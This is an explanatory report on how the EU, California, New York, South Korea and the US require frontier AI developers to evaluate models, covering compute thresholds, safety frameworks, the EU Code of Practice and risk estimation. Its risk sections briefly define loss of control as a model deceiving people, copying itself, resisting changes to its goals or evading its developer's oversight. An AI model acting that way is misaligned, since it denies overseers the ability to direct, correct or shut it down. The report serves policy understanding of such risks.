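# Government Requirements for Evaluating and Documenting Frontier AI Models

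## Who tests frontier models, and which models the rules cover

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Laws in the European Union, California and South Korea now require developers of these models, to varying degrees, to assess how a model could cause large-scale harm, reduce that risk and document what they did. A similar law takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has no such statute, but it runs a voluntary programme in which national security agencies examine models before release.

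Developers do most of the testing themselves. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. The tester may give the model a fixed list of tasks and score the answers (a benchmark), attack it to draw out behaviour that its developer meant to prevent (red teaming), or compare how people manage a dangerous task with and without the model's help (an uplift study). CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says EU guidance expects developers to use all three methods.

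A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from causing or enabling harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or limiting who may use it. A model can have a dangerous ability that a safeguard keeps users from reaching, so testers have to measure the ability and the safeguard separately.

A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses risks, what limits it sets and what it does when a model reaches one. It applies across the company's frontier models, while an evaluation concerns one model at a time. Several companies published frameworks before any law required them. California's legislators acknowledged this in the findings of their 2025 statute, SB 53, but judged that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public (reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

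### Institutes, regulators and security agencies

AI safety institutes test models and develop testing methods, usually without the power to punish developers. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, works with developers by agreement. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says CAISI's testing process began under the Biden administration, which modelled it on the institutes abroad. The firm expects CAISI's technical staff to play a meaningful part in federal reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for publishing anything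 about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

Japan's institute likewise publishes guidance on evaluation and has no enforcement role. South Korea's institute, by contrast, has a legal basis in the country's AI Basic Act, as Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. However, the government ministry, rather than the institute, has the power to order corrections and fine companies that ignore them.

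The strongest regulator is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. A "provider" is the EU's term for the company that puts a model on the market under its own name. The office could begin enforcing the model rules on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A provider must hand over its technical documentation on request. The AI Act also allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself, to require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a provider that refuses.

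The American states have given their officials less authority, and neither California's law nor New York's requires a model to pass a government test before release. In California, the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives incident reports and risk summaries, and the Attorney General can take a developer to court. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and the Attorney General brings the main penalty cases. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department as having broad rulemaking and enforcement authority. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the office may create further reporting and publication duties. Officials in both states can hold a large developer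 to its own published framework.

The federal programme gives security agencies a role. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers choose whether to take part, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. A month earlier, Ball and Frazier (2026) had argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration lacked the authority to make such vetting compulsory. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that a senior official nonetheless said the NSA wanted access to "all" models. The agency's deputy director did not disclose which companies were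 participating.

The term "voluntary" needs qualification because the Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A government without a general licensing power may still have other powers it can use against a particular model.

### How a model comes under the rules

Outside the federal programme, legislators have drawn the line mainly by training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. For the language models in common use, a standard approximation is

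C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it.

The EU has two thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images from text or video from text. The Commission associates that figure with a one-billion-parameter model and a large dataset, which would hold about 17 trillion tokens by the formula above. The threshold is only indicative. The trade news site PPC Land reports an example from the guidelines in which a model above the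 threshold is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it can do a wide enough range of tasks. Providers of general-purpose models must produce documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models and therefore carries systemic risk, the EU term for large-scale harm specific to models of that class. Developers of these models, including open-source developers, have heavier duties on evaluation, risk reduction, incidents and security.

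Once a model crosses this threshold, or the provider learns that it will, the provider must notify the Commission as soon as it can and within two weeks at most. According to PPC Land, the notice must include the compute estimate and the method behind it. The provider may also argue in the notice that the model lacks such capabilities despite its compute. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that stops complying while it waits for an answer risks being in breach for that period.

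The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Most companies that adapt someone else's model fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

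California and New York set their threshold at more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. In both states, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue (in California, counted together with its affiliates over the previous calendar year) is a "large frontier developer." It must also publish a safety framework and report on its assessments of catastrophic risk, the state laws' term for specified kinds of mass harm.

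South Korea also uses 10^26, but as one of three conditions. The system must also represent the state of the art and have the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The law firm ZwillGen explains that all three conditions must be met, and that the duties fall on the developer that trained the system unless someone downstream substantially modifies it. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an exporter guide from the US International Trade Administration, advises American companies to check their position before they launch in the country.

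The US federal order calls for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director sets the threshold. The federal programme has no compute threshold.

These regimes would treat a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data differently. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. In the EU, the model's provider has to notify the Commission and take on the full systemic-risk duties. In California and New York, the model is at about a third of the threshold and is not legally a frontier model. It doesn't meet South Korea's compute condition either.

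Suppose the developer doubles both the parameters and the data. Compute rises fourfold, to 1.44 × 10^26, and the new model crosses every compute threshold. But if the company has $300 million in annual revenue, California imposes only its shorter list of duties: publishing a basic transparency report at release, reporting critical safety incidents, and making no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The EU's systemic-risk duties apply regardless of revenue.

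CSET put GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above the EU's 10^25 threshold in July 2025. But Jie reported that, as of January 2026, the South Korean government believed no existing model, domestic or foreign, met all three of its own criteria. Newer models may well meet them.

### Why compute, if it measures the wrong thing?

The think tank ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute does not reliably predict risk. It proposes that South Korea drop compute as a criterion and have its safety institute test deployed models in high-impact sectors instead.

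The criticism of compute thresholds has considerable merit. Better algorithms and cleaner data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so models with dangerous abilities can eventually fall below a fixed threshold. A small model trained on a large model's answers can pick up much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. A model can also do better on hard problems by working on each for longer, but none of these thresholds counts that computing because it happens after training. Thresholds can also cover models that are no longer at the frontier. GPT-4 remains above the EU's threshold long after better models overtook it. California's legislators conceded part of the point in their findings, writing that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation.

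One argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can know how much compute a model will use before there is a model to test. Companies allocate computing power for large training runs in advance, so the Commission can ask for notice of a model that does not yet exist. A capability test needs a working model, and its result depends on how hard the testers try. The federal benchmark directly measures a capability the government fears, but its threshold is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model qualifies. The benchmark also covers only cyber skills, so it would miss a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if officials draw the criteria narrowly or major developers decline to take part.

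Compute therefore works reasonably well for deciding who has to start testing, but badly for deciding which models are dangerous. The EU's rules come closest to accounting for this, because a provider can argue that a model above the compute threshold should be exempt, and the Commission can decide to include a model below it.

The compute figure comes from the developer, which is a weakness whichever side of the argument is right. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions. The statute requires it to consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

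### What the EU changed in 2026, and where each instrument stands

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in sensitive areas or built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the 10^25 threshold, the notification rule and the duties on general-purpose models. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the regulation neither suspends nor defers those obligations.

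Two changes do affect frontier developers. The AI Office became the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines, and it gained corresponding powers of inspection. The legislators also removed the Commission's option to approve the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary guide to meeting the duties for general-purpose models, through an implementing act. Their recital states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", which corrects CSET's account from a year earlier.

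The White House finalised the federal framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

| Instrument | Date in force | Binding or voluntary | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | Binding | AI Office |
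| The Code | Published 10 July 2025 | Voluntary | AI Office |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | 27 July 2026 | Binding; model duties unchanged | AI Office and national authorities |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Binding | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Binding once in force | Department of Financial Services office; Attorney General |
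| US Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Signed 2 June 2026; framework finalised August 2026 | Voluntary for developers | NSA, with the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026; no investigations or sanctions for at least a year | Binding | Ministry of Science and ICT |

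## How a principle becomes a duty that a developer can breach

The regimes described above start from the principle that a developer should find out what severe harm its models could cause and keep the risk under control. This principle is so general that it is almost impossible to violate, because nobody can say what following it would require. A developer can breach a duty only if a text states what it must do and somebody has the power to compare its conduct with that text. Since 2023 governments have supplied both in several ways, some of which have the developer write most of the text itself.

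### The UK's list and the Seoul promise

In October 2023, days before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out nine practices for developers to consider. The first was "responsible capability scaling". A developer would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause development or release if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

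The paper recommended defining thresholds by specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. It also recommended setting some thresholds low, because a developer might otherwise discover a dangerous ability only after passing the point at which it had planned to act. But the government said it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their own policies for the summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

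Seven months later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies turned the suggestion into a promise to the British and South Korean governments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

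The promise specified what the companies had to do and by when, but it did not assign anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for failure. Shortly after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept it.

By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. METR is a research organisation that evaluates frontier models and introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Ten of the frameworks came from original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two came from Magic and NVIDIA. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection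 AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

Some companies published a framework but still did not keep the promise. According to METR's comparison, three of the twelve companies (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) had no capability thresholds, although thresholds were the core of what the companies had agreed to. Only six had thresholds and conditions for halting both release and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

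### The EU: a short statute and a long code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act turns the principle into four legal duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The article does not specify which tests to run, how much risk is too much, or what providers must document.

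The EU AI Act's *Article 56* provides a way to fill those gaps by having the AI Office encourage and facilitate codes of practice, which providers, national authorities, academics and civil society groups can help write. The legislators also gave companies a reason to cooperate, because the Commission could impose its own common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. The Code was due on 2 May and appeared on 10 July. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

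Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chairs and vice-chairs named on its Safety and Security chapter include Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, but Article 55 of the Act binds them either way. Because the Code gives no presumption of conformity, a company could follow it and still lose a dispute over whether it complied with the Act. A signatory that departs from a measure has not automatically broken the law, but it loses its most convenient way to prove that it complied.

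A company that signs the Code mainly gets a simpler relationship with the regulator. The European Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. It also said at the outset that it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines.

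A company that doesn't sign the Code must show what Article 55 calls "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are adequate. The company must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing these measures with the Code's, so the Code is likely to be the standard even for a company that rejected it. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the office knows less about how they work.

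The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with many smaller companies for which the safety chapter has little practical importance. xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Mistral signed the code, which requires a framework for any model with systemic risk, even though it had broken its Seoul promise to publish one.

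Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, and it will invite signatories to sign any updated version. The Code's role may also shrink, because Article 55 lets providers rely on it only until a harmonised European standard exists. A company that meets such a standard gains a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not provide.

The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

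### California and New York: obey your own framework

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, a document that companies had earlier promised in Seoul. Because the developer must "comply with" its framework, what it writes there becomes a legal obligation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) put the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

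New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same duty. The version that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would also have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amendments removed the ban and rewrote the act to follow California's law.

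Suppose a company's framework allows it to release a model with some ability to assist in making biological weapons, provided that the model refuses 90% of dangerous requests in testing. The model refuses 92%, the company releases it, and somebody uses it to cause a disaster. Because the company followed its framework, neither state can bring a case for breach of the framework. Under New York's original ban, since removed, the Attorney General could have argued that the risk was unreasonable regardless of what the framework allowed. The EU could still make a similar argument, because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, and following a bad plan is not enough to meet that duty.

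The case against the ban was reasonable. "Unreasonable risk" is vague, and a developer would have had to guess before release what a court might decide after a disaster. Engineers also have no agreed method for calculating the probability that a model will contribute to mass harm. A duty to follow a published text is far easier for the company and the court to apply, but it lets the company choose the text.

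### South Korea's ministerial rules and the institutes' agreements

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires the developer of a covered system to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and to set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents. The developer must submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. A presidential decree defines which systems the article covers, and the minister issues the rules on how to carry out the duties and what to submit.

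This arrangement gives a ministry the job that the EU gave to outside drafters and California gave to the companies. Ministers can revise their rules without returning to parliament, which suits a fast-moving technology but also lets a later minister relax them quietly. A developer doesn't have to publish a framework, so outsiders have less to examine than in California. A breach also takes longer to lead to a penalty, because the ministry must first order a correction. If the government was right that no existing model met its criteria, the duty applied to no developer at first.

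The UK has no comparable statute and relies on its institute's agreements with developers, a method the US government has also used. A developer that gives an institute early access to a model may learn about a serious flaw in time to fix it, and the institute gains experience it could not get from documents. But such an agreement creates a duty only between the parties, and a company breaks no law by declining to sign one or letting it lapse. If the terms and the test results stay private, the public cannot tell whether the company kept the agreement.

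### What goes into a framework, and when

The safety framework is the closest the European and American laws come to requiring the same document. The Code calls for a high-level description of everything the company does, or plans to do, to assess and reduce systemic risk. It also calls for specific items, which the table lists beside California's.

| Subject | The Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
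| Limits | Criteria for accepting a risk, including risk tiers, with reasons | How the developer defines and assesses its thresholds |
| Safeguards | What the company would need to have in place at each tier | How it applies safeguards in light of its assessments |
| Forecasts | When it expects a model to exceed the highest tier it has reached so far, with assumptions and uncertainties | No such item |
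| Timing of tests | Trigger points for lighter evaluations, with reasons | How it reviews assessments and safeguards before deciding on release or extensive internal use |
| Outsiders | Whether and how outside parties, including governments, influence decisions to proceed | How it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards |
| Internal use | Part of the general description | How it manages risk from using its own models, including a model that evades oversight |
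| Security and incidents | Part of the general description | How it protects unreleased model weights and responds to critical safety incidents |
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for assessing and reducing risk | Internal governance that ensures the company follows the framework |
| Outside standards | The framework must be state of the art | How it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice |
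| Changes | A changelog that explains how and why | The new text and a justification, published within 30 days of a material change |
| Who reads it | The AI Office, without redactions | The public, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security |

The forecast is the most unusual item. A company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can use estimates made jointly with other developers, but it has to explain its reasoning. This tells the AI Office in advance when the company expects to need stronger safeguards. If the company reaches the tier earlier than it forecast and without those safeguards, the office can refer back to the forecast.

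The Code also requires a company to confirm its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, and no later than two weeks before putting the model on the market. The company must give the AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days of confirmation.

Suppose a provider notifies the Commission on Monday 15 March 2027. It has until 12 April to confirm its framework. If it uses all of that time, it must give the AI Office the text by 19 April and cannot release the model before 26 April. If it wants to release on 5 April, it must confirm the framework by 22 March. On the slower schedule, the AI Office has at least a week with the framework before release, which is enough time to ask questions but hardly enough to test the provider's claims. The Code does not make the release conditional on the office's approval.

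After release, the company must assess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or the company's adherence to it, has become materially inadequate. Those grounds could include a serious incident, a near miss, a new training method, or a safeguard that has stopped working well. In the assessment, the company considers whether its processes suit its models, including those it expects to develop and use over the next 12 months. It also records every instance in which it failed to follow the framework, explains why, and plans how to prevent further failures if they seem likely.

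California also requires a review at least once a year, but its statute does not require the company to document its own lapses as part of that review. The Attorney General may therefore need a whistleblower, an incident or a visible contradiction to discover a lapse.

A developer new to this work can start from the sample framework that METR (2025) drafted and marked up against the Code's requirements. Widely used templates could make frameworks easier to compare, but a company might also adopt a paragraph that has little to do with how the company operates.

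### Can a company write itself an easy rule?

One objection to the framework duty is that the company chooses the standard it must meet. It can write a weak framework at the start, or weaken a good one when it becomes inconvenient.

Solid evidence supports the first half of the objection. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Such thresholds fall far short of the UK's 2023 advice that several observers should be able to agree on whether a model has reached a threshold.

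These scores have limits. The researchers graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and scoring involved judgment. The standard was also severe for a young field, since nuclear engineers have had decades of accidents and near misses to learn from. Still, the wording of the document is what matters under a law that enforces it.

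The wording matters most where a company describes its hardest decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps like pausing development. A company that writes "we will pause" can breach its framework by continuing, whereas "we may consider pausing" would be very hard to breach. California's law therefore gives lawyers a reason to remove the precise commitments that made the voluntary frameworks useful, because each one adds some legal risk. The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company large enough to owe the duty, which equally limits the incentive to remove commitments and the incentive to comply with them.

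One reply to the objection is that publication lets outsiders judge the companies. Stelling and colleagues could grade them only because their frameworks were public, and METR could compare the frameworks and show which ones lacked thresholds. Employees, customers, investors and legislators can use such comparisons. But the record since Seoul suggests that publicity works unevenly. Several companies published frameworks late, and others never did, despite being criticized by name. The reply is also weaker in Europe, where the full framework goes to the AI Office and the Code requires a company to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

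California's ban on false or misleading statements also covers what a large developer says about its compliance with its framework, so a company may not keep a weak framework while telling the public that it follows a strict one. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it does not stop a company from keeping a weak framework that it describes accurately.

Of these replies, only the Code's state-of-the-art requirement directly addresses weak frameworks. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what developers commonly accept as best practice, so a company cannot defend a poor framework by pointing out that its competitors' are equally poor. A framework that combined the best commitment any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. If the AI Office read the requirement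 as calling for something close to that, most companies would have to rewrite their frameworks.

A developer that falls short of the state of the art may not be in breach. The Code says that appropriate measures will "often" require the state of the art, and it exempts a developer that can conclusively rule out systemic risk with less advanced methods. Researchers also disagree about which methods are best. A regulator would find it easier to prove that a framework has no acceptance criteria than that its criteria fall short of the state of the art.

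Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had later made their commitments weaker or less precise without a clear justification. In April 2025, OpenAI said in the second version of its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including a public acknowledgement of the change. Even so, one company's lapse could give another a reason to relax its requirements, and Stelling and colleagues warn that frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry.

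Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0, arguing that one developer's pause would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. The change can be counted as a loosening even if that argument is right, because the earlier text bound the company regardless of what its competitors did. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions, so anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to its policy must first establish which version applied at the time.

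Anthropic had already published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to satisfy California's SB 53, and said that the older policy would remain voluntary. The February revision therefore changed the company's best-known safety commitment without necessarily changing anything that California could enforce. Other developers can also put ambitious promises in one document and legally safer ones in another, though the ban on misleading statements would still cover what they say about both.

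Companies sometimes have good reason to revise a framework. Testers may learn that a threshold measured the wrong thing, or engineers may find a safeguard that works better than the one the company promised, and a law that barred changes would lock in early mistakes. Both laws require companies to explain their revisions so that outsiders can tell improvements from weakened commitments. California lets a company make any material change as long as it publishes a justification, and sets no standard for the quality of that justification. Under the Code, the revised framework must still be at least state of the art, so the AI Office can object to the change itself as well as to a poor explanation of it.

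## Naming the risks and deciding what level is acceptable

A safety framework has to produce a decision about each new model. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the steps. The company identifies the risks its model could create, writes scenarios for each, works out how a scenario would lead to harm, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. It compares the result with criteria it set in advance, leaves a margin for error, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The same test applies when a company continues to develop a model or uses it internally.

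### Which risks the company has to consider

A signatory of the Code first lists possible risks under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples range from major accidents to concentration of power and "non-human welfare". A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, would have a significant impact on the EU market and could spread at scale. The signatory also considers how quickly the harm would occur, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a few people could cause it.

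Four "specified" risks go on the list whatever the company concludes about the others:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents.** This includes making such weapons significantly easier to obtain or more destructive.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, perhaps because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
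- **Cyber offence.** A model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** A model helps someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

California's SB 53 sets a casualty threshold for catastrophic risk, which the Code does not do for any of the risks it names. In AGORA's copy of the text, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human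 oversight.

Legislators in both states settled on these figures late. A July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) described a threshold of more than 100 deaths. New York's original act also used 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition. Under both laws, a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

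The most detailed federal guidance on these steps is voluntary and unfinished. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also called NIST AI 800-1, sets seven objectives for developers: identify potential misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk, mitigate it before deployment, monitor for misuse afterwards, and disclose their practices. The institute published this second draft on 15 January 2025. Five days later President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the orders behind it. Comments closed that March, and a year later NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* still presented the second draft as the current text.

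| Risk | The Code | California and New York | NIST's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Attacks and accidents, including lower barriers for attackers | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Deliberate misuse, with an appendix on chemical and biological risk |
| Cyberattacks | Helping attackers, or automating attacks | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Deliberate misuse, with an appendix on cyber risk |
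| Loss of control | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | The model evades its developer's or user's control | Outside its focus on deliberate misuse |
| Manipulation | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | No separate category | Not among its main examples |
| Minimum harm | No figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | No figure |

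The definitions differ most in practice on cyberattacks. A criminal might use a model to find weaknesses in a hospital network, then personally direct each step of the attack. The Code covers the risk of large-scale attacks of this kind, but California's definition apparently excludes them, however much damage they do, because a human is supervising. California also counts harm separately for each incident, so a model that contributed to one death in each of a thousand incidents would not meet the definition.

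California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion set how severe an incident must be for the law to cover it, not how much risk is acceptable. The statute doesn't specify how likely the incident must be, beyond requiring that the risk be "foreseeable and material", and it leaves developers to define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose such a risk.

### From a scenario to an estimate

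The Code lets the company decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. NIST's draft is more concrete and recommends a "threat profile" for each kind of misuse, which identifies the attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker would have to complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. The chain matters because a model may make one task much easier while another, such as obtaining a controlled material, remains as hard as before.

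The next step in the Code is risk modelling, in which the company systematically traces how the model could lead to harm. The company then estimates the probability and severity of that harm, using its model evaluations and other information, such as past incidents, expert interviews and forecasts.

A small example with invented figures shows how the arithmetic works. A company wants to know how many deaths its model can be expected to cause through biological attacks in the year after release. It estimates that:

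- 20 people or groups will make a serious attempt to use the model for an attack;
- each has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past the safeguards;
- for those who do, the model raises the chance of a successful attack by 1 in 1,000;
- a successful attack would kill 10,000 people.

The annual probability of an attack that would not otherwise have happened is about 20 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. Multiplying this by the severity of 10,000 deaths gives an expected harm of 2 deaths a year. If the company has decided to accept up to 5 expected deaths a year, it can release the model.

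If attackers instead have a 1 in 10 chance of getting past the safeguards and the other inputs stay the same, the expected harm rises to 20 deaths a year, four times the limit, and the company cannot release the same model. The company may also have trouble telling which case it is in. If testers make 30 independent attempts to break the safeguards and all fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. They would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to rule out a rate above 1%, and even then the result would hold only for attackers no better than the testers.

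An average of two deaths a year also hides how the deaths are distributed. In most years nobody would die, but in a very bad year 10,000 people would. Many people would regard that as worse than two people dying in separate accidents every year. A company that considers only the average is treating the two risks as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

The Code doesn't require this sort of calculation. A company may give its estimate as a probability distribution, but it may also use a score such as "moderate" or a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. Words avoid false precision when any number would be a guess. But a company could reasonably describe both 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500 as "unlikely", and its assessment would then not show the tenfold difference that reversed the decision above.

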